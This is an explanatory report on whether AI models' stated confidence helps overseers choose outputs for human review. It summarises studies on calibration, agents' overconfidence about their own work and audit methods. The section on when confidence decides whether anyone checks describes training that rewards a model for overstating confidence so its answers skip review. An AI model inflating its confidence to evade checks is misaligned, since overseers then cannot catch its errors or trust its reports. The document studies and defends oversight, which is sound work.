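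Other overseers have a fixed number of reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) produce more work. These overseers start with the outputs that have the lowest confidence and work upwards until time runs out. This method depends only on the order of the confidence scores, whereas a threshold also depends on their values. If a model gives 95% to familiar outputs and 85% to unfamiliar ones, a reviewer who works upwards will reach the unfamiliar outputs first, but a rule to check everything below 80% will select nothing.

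### A thousand outputs and two hundred checks

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. Of these, 800 are on familiar subjects, with 40 errors (5%), and 200 are on unfamiliar subjects, with 120 errors (60%). Reviewers have time to check 200 outputs. For simplicity, suppose they catch every error in the outputs they check, and that within each group the model's confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right.

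| Confidence on unfamiliar outputs | Errors found | Errors missed | Share wrong among checked outputs | Share wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than on familiar ones | 120 | 40 | 60% | 5% |
| No different | 32 | 128 | 16% | 16% |
| Higher than on familiar ones | 10 | 150 | 5% | 19% |

The model makes the same 160 errors in every row. The reviewers find as many as 120 of them or as few as 10, depending only on the confidence the model states for the 200 unfamiliar outputs. In the last row, the reviewers would find more errors by picking outputs at random.

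A test made up of familiar questions would give the same result in all three cases, so the overseer could not use it to learn which row applies. The value of stated confidence for review depends mostly on unfamiliar questions. These are tested least because they are the hardest to include in a test, since somebody has to know the right answers.

The example treats all errors as equally harmful and equally easy to fix. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should also depend on the impact of an error, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, and how much effort checking takes. A doubtful drug dose may deserve a check before an even more doubtful picture caption.

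### What confidence adds to random checks

In real tests, a model's stated confidence usually helps reviewers, though much less than it could. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had GPT-5-mini decide where one stage of a cancer patient's treatment ended and the next began. The model made 780 decisions for 136 patients and rated its confidence in each from 0 to 10. Clinicians had already determined the right answers, so the researchers could simulate reviewing the patients in several different orders. For each order, they measured how many patients someone would have to check before no more than 5% of all patients still had an uncorrected error.

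| Order of review | Patients checked |
|---|---|
| Random | 82% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' past corrections first | 45% |
| Only patients with an error | 30% |

Stated confidence saved 20 of the 52 percentage points that a perfect ordering would have saved. Some of that saving may have little to do with the model's knowledge of itself. The model rated 96% of its decisions 8 or higher, and the researchers multiplied each patient's ratings together. Three ratings of 9 (0.9 each) multiply to 0.73 and ten multiply to 0.35, so patients with long treatment histories were checked first. Those patients also had more decisions that could be wrong, so ordering patients by the number of decisions alone might have worked nearly as well, but the researchers did not test that.

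The study of financial questions in *Confidently Wrong* applies the review arithmetic to real errors. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions on company filings. One method showed the model its own answer again, had it judge the answer true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Another scored answers with a probe that read the model's activations. The table shows the share of errors a reviewer would find by checking the lowest-scoring 20% of answers. The last two columns cover only errors that the model repeated in all eight fresh answers to the question.

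| Model | All errors: self-assessment | All errors: probe | Repeated errors: self-assessment | Repeated errors: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 45% | 23% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 7% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

Random checks would find 20% of the errors in every column. Choosing answers by self-assessment found 1.5 to 2 times as many errors overall and required one extra pass through the model. On repeated errors, it was hardly better than chance for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama it was much worse than chance, because the reviewer would have checked answers the model was less sure of instead. This resembles the last row of the earlier table, although here the model's confidence was too high on particular errors rather than across a whole subject.

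The probe did better on repeated errors, but its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was trained on one set of financial questions and used on another. *Pinocchio* (2026) also used a trained score instead of the model's stated confidence, and reports that checking the lowest-scored half of outputs would catch 83% of errors.

These results justify using confidence to choose what to check when the alternative is checking at random. Meyer and colleagues recommend it for deciding which claims to verify with outside sources, but not as a guarantee that the other claims are true. They also warn against automatically discarding low-confidence outputs, which could suppress information about underrepresented groups. The same risk would apply to any subject on which a model has seen little text.

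### How people read a model's certainty

In many settings the reviewer is the user, who reads an answer and decides whether to look further. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could not see the models' token probabilities.

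Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The probabilities contained information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure", as they should. They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase of certainty.

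Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's token probabilities, by keeping only the ratings where it did. People's calibration and discrimination both improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because few of them knew the subjects, so people who are warned about an answer still need a way to check it. When participants rejected a model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

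The models in that study are old, but newer models' phrases of certainty can mislead too. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 such phrases. They then fitted a value to each phrase GPT-4o used on a set of science questions, choosing the values that best predicted whether its answers were right.

| Phrase | How people read it | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
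|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

The fitted values rank "I think" above "very likely", although a reader would trust "very likely" more. The exact values deserve little weight because they are not the share of answers that were right, and because the method gave "likely" an implausible value of zero. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's phrases had an AUROC of 0.41 when scored by how people read them, so the more certain phrases tended to go with wrong answers.

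A model's numeric confidence rating can be less reliable than what it says in words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain scenarios when it used words and in 80% when it gave a rating from 1 to 5. A reviewer who saw only the rating would have missed most of the doubt that the model expressed in words.

Showing a model's uncertainty can reduce how much people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with help from a language model. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the model more often but did not help them detect errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Some people apparently took the markings to mean that someone had already checked the answer.

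### Agents that judge their own work

When an agent finishes a long task, an overseer often has only its report that the work is complete. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such reports on 100 difficult programming tasks. Three models from late 2025 each tried to fix a fault or add a feature in a large program. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the probability that the finished change worked. Other copies made estimates before the work began, or after being told to look for bugs.

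| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

An overseer could partly correct for the large overconfidence, as with other hard tasks, but poor discrimination is harder to fix. With 100 tasks, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.12 either way, so some of these models may be moderately good at spotting their failures, though none was clearly good. In ordinary reviews after the work, the copies gave 72% of the failed changes a confidence of at least 70%, so a rule that accepted everything at or above that level would have passed most of the failures.

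Seeing the finished work did not seem to help. In one task, a copy of the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it would have to guess the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the finished code, another copy gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. The plausible logic may have distracted the second copy from whether the setting's name was right.

GPT's average confidence fell from 67% a quarter of the way through the work to 47% three quarters of the way through. Its calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Its confidence dropped by about as much on tasks that would succeed as on those that would fail, so the better calibration would not have helped anyone decide which tasks to stop.

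Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT's estimates fell equally on successes and failures, and rescaling its original estimates improved calibration far more. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, so if the difference is not due to chance, Claude became better at telling successes from failures. Looking for bugs also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

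*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents that act in an environment and must check whether their actions had the intended effects. The agents first predicted almost complete success, then moved their forecasts towards the actual result as the task went on. They judged the final result most accurately after finishing, but their confidence also rose, which left calibration errors of 9% to 35%. They were especially poor at judging their progress late in a task, perhaps because they then had to check both that new steps had worked and that earlier results still held.

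### When confidence decides whether anyone checks

If low-confidence outputs go to a reviewer, training can teach a model to overstate its confidence. Suppose a developer trains a model on records of past work, giving one point for each output the system accepts and none for each output a reviewer rejects. The model has an answer with a 40% chance of being right. If it reports low confidence, a reviewer checks the answer, which earns 0.4 points on average. If it reports high confidence, the system accepts the answer unchecked, and it earns a full point. Training will then favour high confidence on the answers that most need a check.

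Random audits can change the incentive, but only with a heavy penalty. If reviewers check a share *a* of the high-confidence outputs and deduct *L* points for each error, the same answer earns on average

$$1 - 0.6 \times a \times (1 + L)$$

With audits of 5%, this falls below 0.4 only when *L* is more than 19.

A reward can also lean towards overconfidence when honest reporting earns the most. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a family of rewards in which the average reward for reporting *c*, when the true chance of being right is *p*, is proportional to

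$$(pk+1)\ln(ck+1) - ck$$

This is highest when *c* equals *p*. But if *k* is 10 and the true chance is 50%, reporting 70% loses about 37% less than reporting 30%. A model that is uncertain about its own chances will therefore tend to do better by guessing high.

A model can be overconfident because its training rewarded only right answers, as Ma and colleagues argue, or because it has no information about whether it is right. An overconfident model is therefore not proof that training rewarded overconfidence.

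An evaluator can compare stated confidence with token probabilities and a probe to see whether the model has information about its errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. This comparison cannot show whether training caused any such gap.

An evaluator can test whether the prospect of review affects a model's stated confidence by asking the same questions twice, saying once that low confidence ratings go to a reviewer and once that ratings have no effect. The model is equally likely to be right both times, so its ratings should be the same. Models passed a similar test when Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for errors and stated confidence did not change. However, a model that has learned to always sound sure would also pass. The developer's records of what training rewarded would be better evidence, but outside overseers rarely have them.

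### What safeguards can detect

An overseer can test how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in each subject and at each level of difficulty before relying on it. *DelistBench* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an overall figure can hide. Five models searched the web to find out whether particular shares had a delisting announcement (a formal decision to remove them from a stock exchange) by the end of 2020. A separate program estimated each record's risk of error from the model's confidence and features such as the number of citations, and accepted the low-risk records without review.

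For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the program accepted 218 of 300 test records, and only 3.7% of these were wrong. But 44% of the accepted records of actual delistings were wrong, and the published figures imply that all eight accepted errors were among these 18 records. For other models, up to 71% of the accepted delistings were wrong. Delisting records had a higher error rate partly because they also needed the right date and reason to be marked correct, while "no announcement" records needed nothing more. Still, the low overall error rate would have been little help to anyone using the database to find delistings.

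Calibration checks can miss such differences too. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to answers in two subjects and is right 95% of the time in one and 65% in the other. If the subjects are equally common, overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the stated confidence. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* found that an audit based only on scores misses errors that cancel in this way, while one that also uses features of the cases can find them. This works only if the auditor has recorded the relevant feature, which in this example is the subject.

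Tests by subject also need many questions. With 100 unfamiliar questions, 60 of them answered wrongly, an uninformative signal would typically have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62. With 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to between 0.46 and 0.54. Many of the studies described earlier, including the comparison of specialist medical questions, had too few right or wrong answers to determine whether a single model's signal was informative.

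With less effort, an overseer can mix 20 unfamiliar questions with known answers into the model's ordinary work and count how many fall in the lowest fifth by confidence. About four will if unfamiliarity has no effect on confidence, and nearly all will if confidence works as in the first row of the arithmetic. Twenty questions are too few to show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within the unfamiliar group.

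Unanswerable questions test whether a model recognises that a detail is missing or that a question is impossible. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, suggest pairing answerable medical cases with versions that lack necessary details, then measuring both the model's confidence and whether it answers, asks for clarification or abstains. Including the answerable cases shows whether a model simply doubts everything. But a model may pass this test and still be confident about a real fact it never learned, so unanswerable questions cannot replace obscure ones that have answers.

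The most direct way to find errors that ranking by confidence would miss is to check some high-confidence outputs at random. In the example, the overseer could set aside 40 of the 200 checks for outputs that would otherwise go unchecked. If confidence works well, the reviewers would find about 99 errors instead of 120, but they could compare the error rate among low-confidence outputs with the rate among the others. These rates would be 60% and about 8% if confidence works, 16% and 16% if it is uninformative, and 5% and about 18% if it is inverted. Even one batch would usually show whether confidence works.

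*Guarded Commits* (2026) shows what such checks can find, although its system used a fixed rule instead of confidence. The rule let machine translations skip human approval if they passed automatic tests of terms, length and structure. Human reviewers disagreed with about 63% of the translations it let through. Because these were only 8.2% of all the translations, they raised the overall disagreement rate by only 5.2 percentage points. Some disagreements were about style, such as smoothing an awkward sentence, so the share of real errors was probably lower. Random checks will miss a problem in a rare subject unless the overseer samples each subject separately.

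A second model can catch the first model's mistakes if it does not share them. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they often fail on the same questions. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models' predictions before starting work agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these agreements were correct. That is lower than any model's success rate, probably because an agreement counted as correct only if all three models' results matched the shared prediction. When the models looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of these agreements were correct. An overseer could send the disagreements to a person, but many shared errors would remain.

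Outside evidence can reveal errors that every model would repeat. With web access, the share of delistings that Yao and colleagues' models dated to within a week rose by 34 to 48 percentage points. The sources the models cited were less reliable, so a citation helps a reviewer only if somebody opens it. An audit found that the sources at least partly supported 53% of the reported delistings, and that another 39% could not be assessed from the evidence submitted.

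Past corrections are another kind of outside evidence, and in the cancer study they reduced the work of review more than stated confidence did. Oni and colleagues sorted the model's decisions by type, such as a repeated or a newly added drug. They estimated the chance that a decision was wrong as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n + 4}$$

where clinicians had overturned *e* of the *n* similar decisions checked so far, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently they had judged that type of change. If π is 30% and clinicians have overturned six of ten similar decisions, the estimate is 51%. For a type that nobody has checked, π is 50%, whatever the model says about its own certainty.

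This rule is designed to send new kinds of cases to reviewers, which the overseer in the example needs. It worked here because medication changes fall into a few types. Open questions are harder to sort into useful types, and the method has been tested only in simulation, on one group of patients.

### What developers publish about confidence

The documents that developers release with their models give overseers little information about the models' confidence. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration curves. In a November 2026 survey, Hu and colleagues looked for measures of calibration in later technical reports and system cards from ten developers. The survey covers OpenAI's models from GPT-4V to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's from Claude 3 to Claude 4.6 and Google's from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, along with models from Meta, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, Cohere and Moonshot.

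None of the documents compared the model's confidence with its accuracy. Some reported tests of factual accuracy, which measure how often a model is right but not whether it is less confident when it is wrong. The smaller review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no such comparison.

The survey covers only models released before autumn 2026, and developers may measure calibration without publishing it. Hu and colleagues want every benchmark to report calibration alongside accuracy. That would help people who take a confidence figure at face value, but a single calibration figure would not show whether a model is less confident on unfamiliar subjects, or whether its confidence there separates right answers from wrong ones. For overseers to know this, developers would also have to publish that separation, called discrimination, by subject and difficulty, with enough hard questions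 in each group to measure it.
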